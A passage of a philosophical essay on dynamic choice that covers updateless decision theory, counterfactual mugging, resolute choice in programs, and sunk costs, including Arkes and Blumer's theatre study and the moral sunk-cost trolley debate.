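The reply rests on a contested assumption, that rationality sometimes requires people to be indifferent. Many decision theorists reject it because they follow Hume in holding that reason places no limits on what people want for its own sake. Broome argued that rejecting it has a larger consequence than they expect, since without any required indifference the axioms of expected utility theory place no constraint on anyone's preferences. If he is right, nobody can tell whether the mother is consistent without first judging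 whether she has good reason to care how Abigail got the treat.

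## Updateless choice and commitment in artificial agents

A mother who made no plan before the toss has no plan to follow resolutely, but updateless choice still gives her a way to refuse a re-run. She considers policies, which are rules that assign an action to everything she might observe, and picks the one that would have looked best before the coin landed. That policy was to keep the result, whoever won, so she gives the treat to Abigail, who won.

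The idea comes from Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which asks readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm receives a string of data containing all its memories and sensory input, and it must return an output. Any copy that receives the same data will return the same output. The algorithm therefore looks for every place in the world where it runs on that data, then returns the output that makes the world as a whole go best, judged by the probabilities it started with.

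In most theories, the agent updates before it chooses, meaning that it revises its probabilities in light of what it has seen. Dai's algorithm skips this step but still uses evidence. In one of his examples, someone draws balls one at a time from an urn of five red and five white. Before each draw, the algorithm states the probability of red, and a scoring rule rewards accuracy. The policy with the best average score is to state the share of red among the remaining balls, as an updating agent would. After two red draws, that share is 3/8.

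### Paying for a coin that has already landed

The two kinds of agent behave differently in a case that Vladimir Nesov described in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega is a perfectly honest being who can predict what you would do in any situation. It tells you that it tossed a fair coin and, because the coin landed tails, asks you for $100. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you are someone who pays after tails.

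| Policy | After heads | After tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | gain $10,000 | lose $100 | gain $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | nothing | nothing | nothing |

Before the toss, paying is clearly the better policy. Once you know the coin landed tails, paying costs you $100 and brings you nothing. You will never meet Omega again, so you aren't building a reputation. With some warning, you could have signed a contract that fined you $1,000 for refusing, but Omega mentions the game only after the toss.

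Updateless choice differs from resolute choice when the agent has no warning. A resolute person who drinks the toxin is carrying out a plan, but an updateless agent pays Omega even though it never adopted a plan to do so.

Omega need not be a perfect predictor. Suppose it predicts correctly with probability *q*, whichever policy you have. Paying is worth 5,000*q* − 50 on average and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − *q*), so paying is the better policy if *q* is above 0.505. Such a predictor is also more plausible if the agent is a program, because anyone with a copy of the program can give it the message that the coin landed tails and see whether it pays.

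In most decisions, an agent that maximises expected utility does the same thing whether or not it updates. The value of a policy is a sum over everything the agent might observe, where each term is

(probability of the observation) × (expected utility given the observation and the policy's response to it).

If the response to each observation affects only that observation's term, the agent maximizes the sum by maximizing each term, as an updating agent does. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) use this sum in *Understanding Trust* to work out when an updateless agent will behave like an updating one. In Omega's case the two behave differently because your response to tails changes what you receive after heads. Nobody is predicting the mother, but the fairness of her policy depends on what she does after both results together, so she can't divide its value into one term for each result.

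Nesov asked whether paying Omega counts as winning, and his readers disagreed. One argued that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who pays after tails had better pay when tails comes up. But a disposition can be good to have and still foolish to act on, as in Parfit's story of a man who made himself irrational to defeat a robber.

Another reader offered a more everyday case. A company sells $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, and only two tickets are left, one of them the winner. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks you for the $100. Many people would pay him. However, Bob is a friend, and you may want him to do the same again. It is also unclear whether Bob, like Omega, would hand over a winning ticket only to someone who would have paid for a losing one.

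Refusing looks worse in a symmetrical version of the game. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid had it landed the other way. An updateless agent ends up $9,900 richer after either heads or tails. An agent that considers only the side that came up sees that paying won't affect its reward, so it refuses either way and gets nothing. This shows that an agent can end up poorer for certain by ignoring what it would have done if the coin had landed differently, though it doesn't prove that you should pay in the original game, where payers lose money after tails.

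Someone who finds paying absurd might accept it as a way of cooperating with their past self. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes such behavior this way and treats it as a consideration separate from decision theory proper. But in Omega's game your past self never asked for anything, so you would be honouring a request it would have made if it had known about the game.

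### A couple who choose a city

An agent that pays Omega may still satisfy the independence axiom when it ranks whole policies. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, gives up that axiom too. His example is a married couple deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston if these were their only options. But Bob has an 80% chance of getting a job in California. He would like living there far more than in either city, and Alice likes California about as much as Boston. They agree to go to California if he gets the job. Because this plan is so good for Bob, they also agree to move to Atlanta if he doesn't get it.

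In a simple version of Garrabrant's rule, the couple multiply Alice's expected utility by Bob's and choose the plan with the largest product. These utilities fit his story:

| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Boston | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 4.4 | 8.4 | 36.96 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 4 | 8.8 | 35.2 |

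The couple violate independence because they prefer Boston to Atlanta, but prefer a 20% chance of Atlanta to a 20% chance of Boston when the remaining 80% is California.

Now suppose that Bob doesn't get the job, and someone offers to let the couple move to Boston instead of Atlanta for a penny. If they compare the cities afresh, they pay, because Boston's 16 is more than Atlanta's 12, although they could have planned on Boston for nothing. Garrabrant replies that an updateless couple don't want the exchange, because they still count the futures in which Bob got California. The same holds if they never made a plan. They might have accepted the job and forgotten about the other cities before the funding disappeared overnight. They then ask what they would have planned if they had considered this possibility, and move to Atlanta.

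Machina treated Benjamin's lost chance in the same way, and the arithmetic is the same too. If each child's utility is 1 with the treat and 0 without it, the product of their expected utilities is *p*(1 − *p*), the function used earlier for the mother. Garrabrant's defence works against this money pump, since a couple who don't want to exchange cities won't pay to do so. But Bob ends up in his least favourite city because of a job he never had. Whether that is fair to him depends, as with Benjamin, on whether having had a good chance is worth anything if the good outcome didn't happen.

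Garrabrant thinks one person can reasonably treat their own competing desires in the same way. This is harder to accept, because a person torn between two cities has nobody to compensate for the disappointment and could choose the one that now seems better.

### Which observations to ignore

The couple's answer depends on how far back they look. With the utilities above, they should choose Atlanta only if Bob's chance of the job was more than one in four. Judging from last week, when it was 80%, they should move to Atlanta. But on their wedding day they might have given such a job one chance in a hundred, which would have made Boston the best policy. Both choices are updateless. To get one answer, they have to decide which observations to ignore, and updateless choice doesn't specify which ones.

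Nesov's readers ran into the same problem. One imagined a being called No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega and nothing to anyone who would have paid. If you meet No-mega with probability *n* and Omega otherwise, being someone who pays Omega is worth $4,950(1 − *n*) and being someone who refuses is worth $10,000*n*. Refusing is better if *n* is more than about a third. If you judge the choice from before you met either being, you have to estimate *n*. If you judge it from when you knew you were dealing with Omega but not how the coin had landed, you pay. If you judge it from when you also knew the coin had landed tails, you refuse.

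Looking further back also means relying on earlier beliefs, which may be worse. Demski and colleagues consider this problem especially serious for a program that is uncertain about the results of its own calculations. Before the program has had time to think, its beliefs about those results can be almost anything, so there may be little other reason to follow a policy that those beliefs favour.

They would like such an agent to use what it learns unless it has a good reason not to, and they illustrate this with a biased coin. Every degree of bias is equally likely, and Omega shows you some practice tosses before the real one. After tails it asks for $10, and after heads it gives $100 to those who would have paid. What you should do depends on how Omega makes its prediction:

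- If Omega considers only what you would do after the practice tosses you saw, you should use them to estimate the bias. You should then pay unless the chance of tails is above 10/11.
- If Omega averages over what you would do after every possible series of practice tosses, you should pay whatever you saw.

An updateless agent therefore uses the practice tosses when Omega's prediction takes them into account, and ignores them otherwise. Demski and colleagues do not yet know how to get the same behavior when the agent is uncertain about the result of a calculation.

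A calculation can replace the coin toss. Suppose Omega asks for $100 if the trillionth digit of π is odd, and if it is even, rewards agents that would have paid had it been odd. An agent that expects this offer has a reason not to work out the digit, because it might refuse to pay once it knew the digit was odd. But avoiding mathematics would interfere with its many other uses for it. The agent could try to learn everything and then decide what to ignore, but that decision would depend on what it had learned.

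Updateless agents can also harm one another. Imagine two agents in a dispute, each of which can yield or stand firm. These are the payoffs to one of them:

| | The other yields | The other stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 2 | 1 |
| Stand firm | 3 | −10 |

An agent that can visibly commit to standing firm gets 3, because the other's best response is to yield. An agent that waits to see what the other does may have to yield. Both therefore have a reason to commit early, before they learn anything about each other. Suppose each is at first 95% sure that the other will yield. Standing firm is then worth 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 10 = 2.35, and yielding is worth 1.95. Both commit to standing firm, and both get −10. An agent that had waited and responded to the other's choice would have got at least 1.

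These objections matter much less for the mother. She knows the odds of a fair coin, the moment before the toss is a natural point from which to judge policies, and Benjamin isn't trying to commit himself before she does. She also needs no separate rule about when to abandon a plan. If she learns that Abigail is allergic to nuts, she gives the treat to Benjamin, because the best policy before the toss already included giving it to him in that case.

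### Building an agent that keeps its plans

It is uncertain whether people can keep a plan they no longer want to follow, but a programmer can write a policy into a program before the program has observed anything. At that point she has good reason to want it to pay Omega. In the discussion of Dai's post, one reader proposed that an AI should imagine its creator filling in a table with the best response to every possible input, and then return the entry for the input it has received. Another reader called this "pass the buck" decision theory.

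A program that can edit its own code may have reason to make a similar change. LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that the two most common decision theories both lead an agent to refuse to pay Omega after tails, although the agent would have agreed to pay if asked before the toss. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it brings about, and evidential decision theory by what it is evidence for. An agent following either theory has an incentive to modify itself, which is risky. The sophisticated mother had the same incentive when she was willing to pay 50 cents for a ban on second tosses.

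As with the mother, the timing of the commitment matters. A program that follows causal decision theory may rewrite itself to pay when Omega's future coins land tails. But if it knows that a coin landed tails yesterday, it has no reason to rewrite itself to pay in that case, so it doesn't become fully updateless.

A designer who wants a program to keep its plans still has to work out which plan is best. Backward induction needs only 20 comparisons for a tree with 20 choice nodes and two options at each, but it can give bad results for agents that violate the independence axiom. Comparing whole plans avoids this problem, but the same tree has 2²⁰ plans, more than a million.

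Jaffray (1998), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, looked for a method that keeps most of the speed. His example uses an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Suppose that an agent judges each bet by the worst possible mixture of colours. It can enter a game in which it sees a coin toss and then places a bet:

- It can bet on red, for $100 if it is right.
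- If the coin landed heads, it can instead take $2 for certain and $100 if the ball is black.
- If the coin landed tails, it can instead take $2 for certain and $100 if the ball is yellow.

It can instead decline the game and get $1 for certain, plus $100 if the result is either heads and black or tails and yellow.

| Plan | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| Enter, then bet on red | $33.33 |
| Decline | $34.33 |
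| Enter, then bet on black after heads and yellow after tails | $35.33 |

The agent would like to follow the last plan because the coin gives it a known one-third chance of winning. But after heads, there may be no black balls, so the agent values a bet on black at only $2 and a bet on red at $33.33. The same is true of yellow after tails. A sophisticated agent foresees that it will bet on red, so it declines the game. Yet the last plan would have paid exactly $1 more than declining, whatever happened with the coin and the ball. Declining is therefore dominated, meaning that another available plan never pays less and sometimes pays more.

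Jaffray's procedure avoids dominated plans:

1. Choose several sets of positive weights for the possible states of the world, and treat each set as if it were a set of probabilities.
2. For each set, find the plan with the highest expected payout. Backward induction works here because the calculation is an ordinary average. No other plan can dominate the one it finds.
3. Keep only the parts of the tree that these plans use, and work back through them from the end. At each choice node, pick the continuation that the agent likes best, but consider only continuations that belong to one of the plans.

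Because the procedure never joins pieces from different plans, it always selects an undominated one. In the urn example it can't select declining, but it may select betting on red, which no other plan dominates even though the agent ranks it lowest at the start. The agent's initial ranking therefore doesn't settle the choice alone, and Jaffray describes the procedure as cooperation between successive selves, as McClennen did.

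He also considered a weaker form of cooperation, in which each self rules out a move only if every plan containing it is dominated. The agent then makes a sophisticated choice among the remaining moves. This is enough to stop a money pump, since an agent that refuses to pay keeps its money and has the same opportunities. For the same reason, it would stop the mother from paying for a re-run if the results differ only in cost and in which child gets the treat, but it wouldn't stop her from accepting a free one. It can also fail in more complicated decision trees, where an agent may combine moves from several undominated plans into a dominated one.

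Jaffray thought it unrealistic to expect each self to accept a loss of any size for the sake of an undominated plan. He therefore allowed a self to reject any continuation that is worse than its best available one by more than a fixed amount. With this limit, the procedure may find no plan that all the selves accept. A program's designer can avoid this by setting the limit as high as necessary, but a person can't raise their own limit simply by deciding to.

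### Judging a policy by its worst outcomes

Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding it for good results, usually to maximize its average reward. A designer who worries about rare failures may prefer a risk-sensitive criterion such as conditional value at risk, the average over a fixed share of the worst outcomes. An agent that applies this criterion again partway through a task may abandon the policy that was best by the same criterion at the start.

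Suppose a program judges each option by the average of the worst half of its outcomes. The program's project has a 1/4 chance of failing at once and paying nothing. If the project survives, the program can take $40 or a gamble that pays $90 with probability 2/3 and $30 with probability 1/3.

| Option if the project survives | Value at the start | Value after the project survives |
|---|---|---|
| Take the $40 | $20 | $40 |
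| Take the gamble | $15 | $50 |

At the start, half of the worst half of outcomes is failure, which pays nothing. With the gamble, the $30 prize makes up the rest, for an average of $15. With the $40, the average is $20, so the program plans to take the $40. Once the project has survived, the worst half of the gamble consists of the one-third chance of $30 and a one-sixth chance of $90, for an average of $50. If the program applies the criterion afresh, it takes the gamble.

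This program would never keep tossing as the mother does, because an average of the worst outcomes can't exceed the best outcome. After winning the top prize, it has no reason to re-run the gamble. But it has the same reason as the sophisticated agent to limit its later choices. If it foresees that it will re-plan, it should be willing to pay up to $5 at the start to have the gamble removed.

It can also keep to its plan by remembering a single number. For any gamble *X*, the average over the worst share *α* of outcomes is equal to the largest value that the expression

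*t* − (expected amount by which *X* falls short of *t*)/*α*

can take for any target *t*. For the program's best initial plan, the target is $40. From then on, the program can simply try to make its expected shortfall below $40 as small as possible. Taking the $40 leaves no shortfall, while the gamble falls $10 short a third of the time, so the program takes the $40. This is an ordinary expected-utility problem, and backward induction solves it. The program still violates separability, because a program that began its task after the project had survived would set a target of $90 and take the gamble.

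### When a program would leave itself alone

If a program can edit its own code, its designer also needs to know whether it will keep the decision procedure she gave it. Demski and colleagues say an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version when given the chance. They give several conditions under which updateless agents trust themselves and describe their proofs as mathematical sketches.

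The simplest result concerns an agent that compares whole policies and picks the best. The result assumes that the agent's success depends on what it does and not on how it decides. For example, walking east may lower the agent's payoff, but the programming language it runs on has no effect. For every policy that involves self-modification, another then leads to the same outward behavior without it and is equally good. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it might still do so when it is indifferent.

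Demski and colleagues state this result for agents that maximise expected utility, but the proof needs only a ranking of whole policies, so it also applies to a program that ranks policies by the mother's standard of fairness. Such a program would not need to ban itself from tossing again, because it already predicts that it will refuse.

The result has a practical weakness, since no realistic agent can work out its response to every possible observation in advance. Dai's original algorithm chooses one response at a time, but this can produce a worse combination of responses. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, and is then told that it is choosing for the second time. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it expects to press red on the other occasion,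 it does better to press red now, so it may end up with $5 instead of $10. The mother makes the same mistake when she follows Machina's rule and ends up with the wasteful plan of always tossing again.

An agent that chooses one response at a time might therefore want to rewrite itself as one that compares whole policies. Demski and colleagues can show that it won't if they assume it never faces such coordination problems. They find this unsatisfying, because the agent then trusts itself only by assuming its choices are good.

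A further theorem lets the agent reason about its own procedure without knowing what it will choose, but requires several other assumptions. Each self-modification may change only one response. The agent must also either know in advance how good its best later choice will be or overestimate it. The paper compares this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. These results don't establish whether the agent's starting beliefs are any good, and an agent with terrible beliefs can be perfectly content with a procedure that relies on them.

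Experiments could test whether an actual program keeps its plans. A language model, a program trained to produce text, would be a convenient subject. An experimenter could ask it for a plan before the first toss, report the result, and then offer one re-run after another at a fixed price. She could also describe the same options to a fresh copy of the model, telling it only that Abigail has the treat. This would test separability more cleanly than an experiment on people, who can't forget a toss they have just watched. If the model kept the result only when it had been told about the toss, the past would have affected its choice. The experimenter would still have to find out whether the model was responding to Abigail's win or to the cost of the toss.

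## Whether keeping a result means honouring a sunk cost

Suppose that a neighbour charges the mother 50 cents to toss the coin, and Abigail wins. If the mother then refuses a second toss, a critic may accuse her of honouring a sunk cost, that is, of letting the 50 cents influence her choice. But she refuses because the first toss gave Benjamin a real chance, and the 50 cents makes no difference. She would still keep the result if the neighbour had tossed the coin for free. If she found out that the coin had heads on both sides, she should toss a fair one, even though she had already spent the 50 cents.

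Doody, in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*, uses a similar test. You honour a sunk cost if you choose one option but would have chosen the other had you not paid the cost, with everything else the same. The mother does not honour a sunk cost by this test, but she still violates separability, because she would toss a coin if nobody had tossed one yet.

At least three things in the past could bear on her choice:

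| Kind of past | In the mother's case | Does the usual advice on sunk costs exclude it? | Does separability exclude it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources spent | The 50 cents | Yes | Yes |
| Risks borne | Benjamin's half chance | No | Yes |
| Plans or promises made | Telling the children that the toss would settle it | No | Yes |

People confuse the advice to ignore sunk costs with the broader rule that only present and future consequences should count, because economists often use the rule to justify the advice. In *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, Nozick (1991) attributes this rule to economists and argues that it may be the right way to maximise profits but is wrong in general. For example, we think a commitment to someone else matters even apart from the later consequences of breaking it.

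### Where to draw the line

The usual argument for ignoring a sunk cost is that it cancels, as the $120 did for the gambler who paid $40 for each re-run. The 50 cents also cancels, because it leaves the mother poorer by the same amount whether she keeps the result or tosses again. Benjamin's half chance is in the past too, but it doesn't cancel, because keeping the result leaves the children with equal chances overall, while tossing again gives Benjamin three in four. An agent following Machina's rule therefore counts borne risk and ignores money spent, except for how poor it leaves her.

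This distinction doesn't hold for someone who cares about waste. If a traveller thinks a trip is worth more because it stops $100 from going to waste, the $100 doesn't cancel out for him either. We need a reason to take the mother's concern for fairness more seriously than his dislike of waste.

An example in Walton's *The Sunk Costs Fallacy or Argument from Waste* suggests a difference between keeping a result and honouring a sunk cost. Hillary has paid for a canal that is now half dug. An economist would say that she has no more reason to finish it than if the half-canal were a natural feature of the landscape. Nobody can complain if Hillary stops digging, but Abigail can complain if her mother takes back a treat that Abigail won fairly.

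So one could let the past count only when it has given someone a claim. Promises and fair lotteries give people claims, but spending money usually doesn't. If Hillary had promised the canal to a town, the promise would give her a reason to finish it, however little she had spent. The mother can then ignore sunk costs and still refuse Benjamin.

The principle is less help to people who gamble only for themselves. Doody points out that nobody who has paid for fire insurance feels any pressure to burn the house down because it survived. The owner has spent money and borne a risk, but neither gives him a reason to do anything now. Someone with the Allais preferences who lets a missed prize affect his choice can't appeal to anyone's claim, and neither can someone who drinks Kavka's toxin to keep a private plan, so both need a different defence.

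### How far people honour what they have spent

The best-known evidence that people honour sunk costs comes from a theatre experiment in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985). Arkes and Blumer studied the first 60 people who came to buy season tickets for the Ohio University Theater's 1982–83 season. Once a customer had asked for a season ticket, the seller charged the full $15 or gave a discount of $2 or $7, in an order the researchers had randomised. Arkes and Blumer excluded six people who were buying as couples, and used colour-coded stubs to count how many tickets each group used.

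| Price paid | People | Average tickets used, first five plays | Average tickets used, last five plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used about 0.8 more tickets than those in either discount group. All of them already had their tickets, so what they had paid should have made no difference.

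The result is weaker than its fame suggests. The difference was significant only in one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction, and it disappeared in the second half of the season. In the overall analysis, price had no significant effect. A $2 discount also reduced attendance as much as a $7 one, so getting any discount may have mattered more than the amount spent.

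Arkes and Blumer also gave students imaginary choices. In one, you have bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and a $50 trip to Wisconsin, then discover that they fall on the same weekend. You expect to enjoy Wisconsin more, but 33 of 61 students chose Michigan. In another version, you win a free trip and must choose between the same two places. There, 44 of 86 students chose Michigan, though they had spent nothing. So students in the first version may have chosen Michigan because its higher price made it seem the better trip, not because they were honouring a sunk cost.

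The most striking numbers come from a question about an aircraft company. A competitor has started selling a better plane, and you must decide whether to spend the last $1 million of your research money on your company's plane. When the project was already 90% complete, 41 of 48 students chose to finish it. When nobody had started it, only 10 of 60 chose to begin. But the $1 million buys a finished $10 million plane in the first case and only a $1 million plane in the second. Arkes and Blumer noticed this and ran a version in which the new project would cost $10 million. Again only 10 of 60 chose to begin, but they had to spend ten times as much to get the plane as the students who were finishing the project. A fairer comparison would offer students a plane that was 90% complete and had cost them nothing, like the natural half-canal.

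In their cleanest question, you have two identical ready meals, one bought for $3 and the other for $5, and you can eat only one. Most students had no preference, but 21 chose the $5 meal and two chose the $3 one. Nothing about the meals explains this difference, although eating the more expensive one does no harm.

Nautilus' *The Mental Glitch That Makes Us Throw Good Money After Bad* reports that the sunk-cost effect was one of ten findings that a large consortium of researchers reproduced. This makes the effect more likely to be real, but it doesn't fix the problems with the theatre experiment. Some apparent cases may be reasonable, because someone who has forgotten why they began a project can treat a large past investment as a sign that it once looked promising. The economists Baliga and Ely tested for this in an investment game, described in Quartz's *There’s actually reason to throw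 good money after bad*. Players still gave weight to sunk costs when they had enough information to make up for anything they had forgotten.

Arkes and Blumer explain the effect with prospect theory, in which people judge results as gains or losses from a starting point and each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. This can make a losing gambler pay too much for a re-run. Suppose that winning *x* dollars is worth √*x* to her and losing *x* dollars is worth −√*x*. She can pay $52 for a re-run with an even chance of winning $100.

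- *If she has not gambled before:* she ends up $48 ahead or $52 behind. The average value is (√48 − √52)/2 = −0.14, so she refuses.
- *If she is already $120 down:* stopping is worth −√120 = −10.95. Paying leaves her $72 or $172 down, which is worth −(√72 + √172)/2 = −10.80. She accepts.

This gambler therefore replaces a known result because she honours her losses, whereas the mother keeps one because she counts Benjamin's lost chance. Advice to ignore sunk costs would help the gambler, but it would not imply that the mother should toss again.

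### Buying the ticket in advance

Nozick thought a tendency to honour sunk costs could be useful. He would like to go to more plays, but he knows that on the evening itself he will often prefer to stay at home. So he buys tickets in advance, even though he could get them at the door, and he goes more often because he doesn't want to waste them. The Prindle Institute (2022) points out that the tendency can also convince other people. A friend who doubts that you will go to a concert may believe you once you show them the ticket. Similarly, Benjamin might stop arguing if he knew how much his mother hated to waste the neighbour's fee.

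The economist Amartya Sen asked Nozick why the earlier preference for going out should prevail over the later one for staying in. Nozick suggested that we should usually follow the preference we hold for most of the time, including the time after the event. The theatre-goer looks forward to going for weeks and is later glad that he went, so his reluctance on the evening is unrepresentative.

This gives the mother a reason to side with her earlier self. Before the toss she doesn't want to pay for a re-run, and after the last offer has passed she would rather have the 50 cents back. She wants to pay only while a re-run is on offer. But if the offers continued for years, she might spend most of her time wanting to pay. Nozick saw this difficulty and treated his test as a guide that other considerations could override.

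Steele (1996) rejected the defence of sunk costs. According to Walton, he replied that buying the ticket early changes the later decision, because the theatre-goer no longer has to pay at the door. That would explain why someone goes if only the price had put him off, but not Nozick's case, in which the theatre-goer would rather stay at home even if entry were free.

A better objection is Parfit's (2001) against Gauthier, that a disposition can be rational to acquire but irrational to act on. The theatre-goer may be wise to buy tickets so that his dislike of waste will make him go, even if that dislike is unreasonable. Someone without that dislike could get the same result by promising to pay a friend $50 if he stayed at home. Nozick's argument therefore shows that honouring sunk costs can be useful, but it gives the theatre-goer no reason on the evening to think that the money he spent should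 count.

### Redeeming past efforts and hiding past mistakes

The philosopher Thomas Kelly tried to give a reason to honour sunk costs in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004). We can't change what people did, but we can affect whether they did it in vain. When we act so that they didn't, Kelly says in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004), we redeem their efforts. If your colleagues died before finishing a vaccine, you may want to finish it partly for their sake. Their sacrifice won't make the vaccine more effective, but finishing it makes their work part of a success.

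Kelly's argument goes further than the claim that finishing things is good for your reputation. In a discussion on Crooked Timber's *Sunk Costs* (2004), the philosopher Brian Weatherson explained that Kelly means to defend doing something now because it makes sense of something in the past. He had wondered whether every argument for letting the past count also supported honouring sunk costs, but he wasn't convinced. The mother's case supports his doubt, since a fair toss gives her a reason to keep the result even when she has made no sacrifice to redeem.

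It is hard to know when redeeming past efforts is a good enough reason to continue. Kelly cites the philosopher Gilbert Harman's observation that people want their past efforts to matter so much that they often adopt new goals to make those efforts useful. Someone who can always find such a goal will never have to admit a failure. Redemption may give him a reason to continue, but he still has to weigh it against the disadvantages of continuing.

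In *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self* (2020), Kauppinen agrees that it is irrational to care about sunk costs, but argues that a past investment isn't sunk if we can still change its significance. For example, finishing a half-written book can make the years already spent on it part of an achievement. The argument keeps the textbook rule by narrowing what it covers, and we still have to decide which past efforts are worth completing.

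Doody's explanation is less noble. He says you suffer diachronic misfortune when your choices leave you with something worse, by your own standards, than you could have got by choosing differently. If you pay $100 for an opera ticket and stay at home, you would plainly have done better to stay at home and keep the $100. If you go, other people can believe that everything went as you wanted, and you may be able to believe it too.

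Doody tests this against other explanations. Suppose the ticket office accidentally gives you an opera ticket instead of a $100 bill in your change. You are out $100 and have a ticket, but you feel little pressure to go, because nobody could infer from the accident that you ever wanted to. Or suppose you rent an expensive raincoat for a camping trip and the weather is perfect. You feel no need to wear it, since wearing it in the sun would only draw attention to your mistake. He also cites several studies in which people honoured sunk costs less when everyone could see that investing more would be worse than never having started.

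Doody argues that a social creature can reasonably want to appear competent and consistent, so it isn't always irrational to go to the opera. But the benefit he describes lies in the future, in what others will think of you and what you will think of yourself. Someone who considers only the future can count it too, so his argument doesn't require giving up separability. It also doesn't explain why the mother refuses a re-run, since she has no bad decision to hide when she keeps the result of a free toss.

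### Abraham at the foot of the mountain

A past choice may have more weight when considerations about the future don't favour either option. The philosopher John Broome illustrates this with the story of Abraham, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. God tells Abraham to take his son Isaac to a mountain and sacrifice him. Broome supposes that obeying God and saving Isaac are such different values that neither option is better, and the two aren't equally good. In that case Abraham's preferences are incomplete.

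A small improvement can distinguish incomplete preferences from indifference. In the encyclopedia's example, Kay can't say whether a six-day beach holiday with her children is better or worse than a two-month painting course. If she were indifferent, adding a seventh day at the beach would make her prefer the holiday. She still can't say which is better, so the two original options aren't equally good to her.

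Abraham has three possible results:

1. He stays at home and saves Isaac.
2. He sets out, turns back at the foot of the mountain and saves Isaac.
3. He sacrifices Isaac.

Setting out and then turning back is worse than staying at home, because setting out has already damaged Isaac's trust in Abraham. But neither is better or worse than obeying. Abraham may therefore set out, since staying at home isn't better than obeying. At the foot of the mountain he may turn back, since obeying isn't better than saving Isaac. Each choice seems permissible, yet together they lead to a result that is definitely worse than staying at home.

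The psychologists Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie think this kind of problem can make it rational to stick to an arbitrary choice. According to IESE Business School's summary of their argument, *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025), people with incomplete preferences sometimes have to choose without a preference to guide them. Sticking to that choice gives them consistency and stability later. Someone who kept switching between two careers, neither of which was better, could pay for both kinds of training and never use either.

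We can turn this into a rule against settling for something worse than an option you have already turned down. Under this rule, Abraham shouldn't turn back, because he could have saved Isaac without damaging Isaac's trust by staying at home. The rule violates separability, since it makes his choice depend on an option he no longer has, but it doesn't require him to honour the damage as a sunk cost. If a servant had taken Isaac to the mountain without asking, the trust might be just as damaged, but Abraham could bring Isaac home without breaking the rule, because he would have turned nothing down.

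The rule also protects the mother from paying for every re-run if she can't rank Abigail's win against a fresh toss minus 50 cents. Without it, she could keep paying without ever choosing something she ranks lower. However, the rule doesn't justify finishing a project when stopping is clearly better. It would also commit Abraham to killing his son because of an earlier choice he made without sufficient reason. If he has a strong moral reason to turn back, consistency with that choice seems a poor reason to go on.

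### When the cost already paid is a life

The problem is more serious when the sunk cost fell on other people. *Moral Sunk Costs* describes a runaway trolley heading towards five people. If you pull a lever, the trolley may stop harmlessly. If it doesn't stop, it runs along a loop, kills one person and comes back towards the five. Someone else is then put on the loop, and you can pull the lever again with the same odds. Suppose that saving the five would justify at most one expected death. If you pull the lever once and someone dies, may you pull it again?

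Jeff McMahan and David Rodin hold the Prospective View, on which you should consider only the harm and good still to come. Since your choice now has the same risks and benefits as before, you may pull the lever again. Cécile Fabre and Darrel Moellendorf hold the Quota View, on which the aim of saving the five justifies only a fixed total amount of harm. One death reaches that limit, so you must stop. The same dispute arises in war, when an army has already killed as many civilians as its aim could justify but could now achieve that aim by killing a few more.

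McMahan objects that the Quota View can forbid saving five lives even when doing so would add only a trivial harm. Suppose that after the first death the person on the loop risks losing only a finger. Moellendorf replies that we could revise our original judgement to say that the five lives were worth one death and a small extra risk. But if the lever fails again, we would have to revise the judgement again, and after enough failures the total would be more than anyone could have accepted at the start. It would still seem wrong to let five people die to save the next finger.

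The Prospective View has the opposite problem, because it sets no point at which you must stop. If the odds are even, the first ten pulls will all fail about one time in a thousand. Ten people would then have died in an attempt to save five, and pulling the lever again would still be permissible under this view.

Planning from the start doesn't automatically support the Quota View, however. If you pull the lever until the trolley stops, the expected number of deaths is

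½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1.

So this policy meets the original limit of one *expected* death, and a resolute agent who adopted it would keep pulling after each failure. To justify stopping after the first death, you have to limit the *actual* number of deaths, whatever the expected number was at the start. Supporters of the Quota View therefore need more than the idea that people should keep to their plans.

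*Moral Sunk Costs* proposes a compromise called the Discount View. On this view, we have two kinds of reasons to save the five, one because their well-being is valuable and the other because each of them has a moral status we must respect. The first kind keeps its full weight however many attempts have failed, so a tiny further risk is always acceptable. The second weakens with each death, at a rate the paper doesn't specify, so at some point we must stop imposing the same large risk.

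One argument for this discount is that the five have already had a fair chance of survival, which weakens their claim to another. This resembles the reply that Benjamin has had his chance. But when Benjamin lost, Abigail won the treat, and he would be asking their mother to take it from her. When the first rescue fails, nobody else gains a claim to what the five need. The next person on the loop has a strong claim not to be killed, but he already had it before the first pull. The five's earlier chance is therefore a weaker reason to refuse them another than Benjamin's is to refuse him one.

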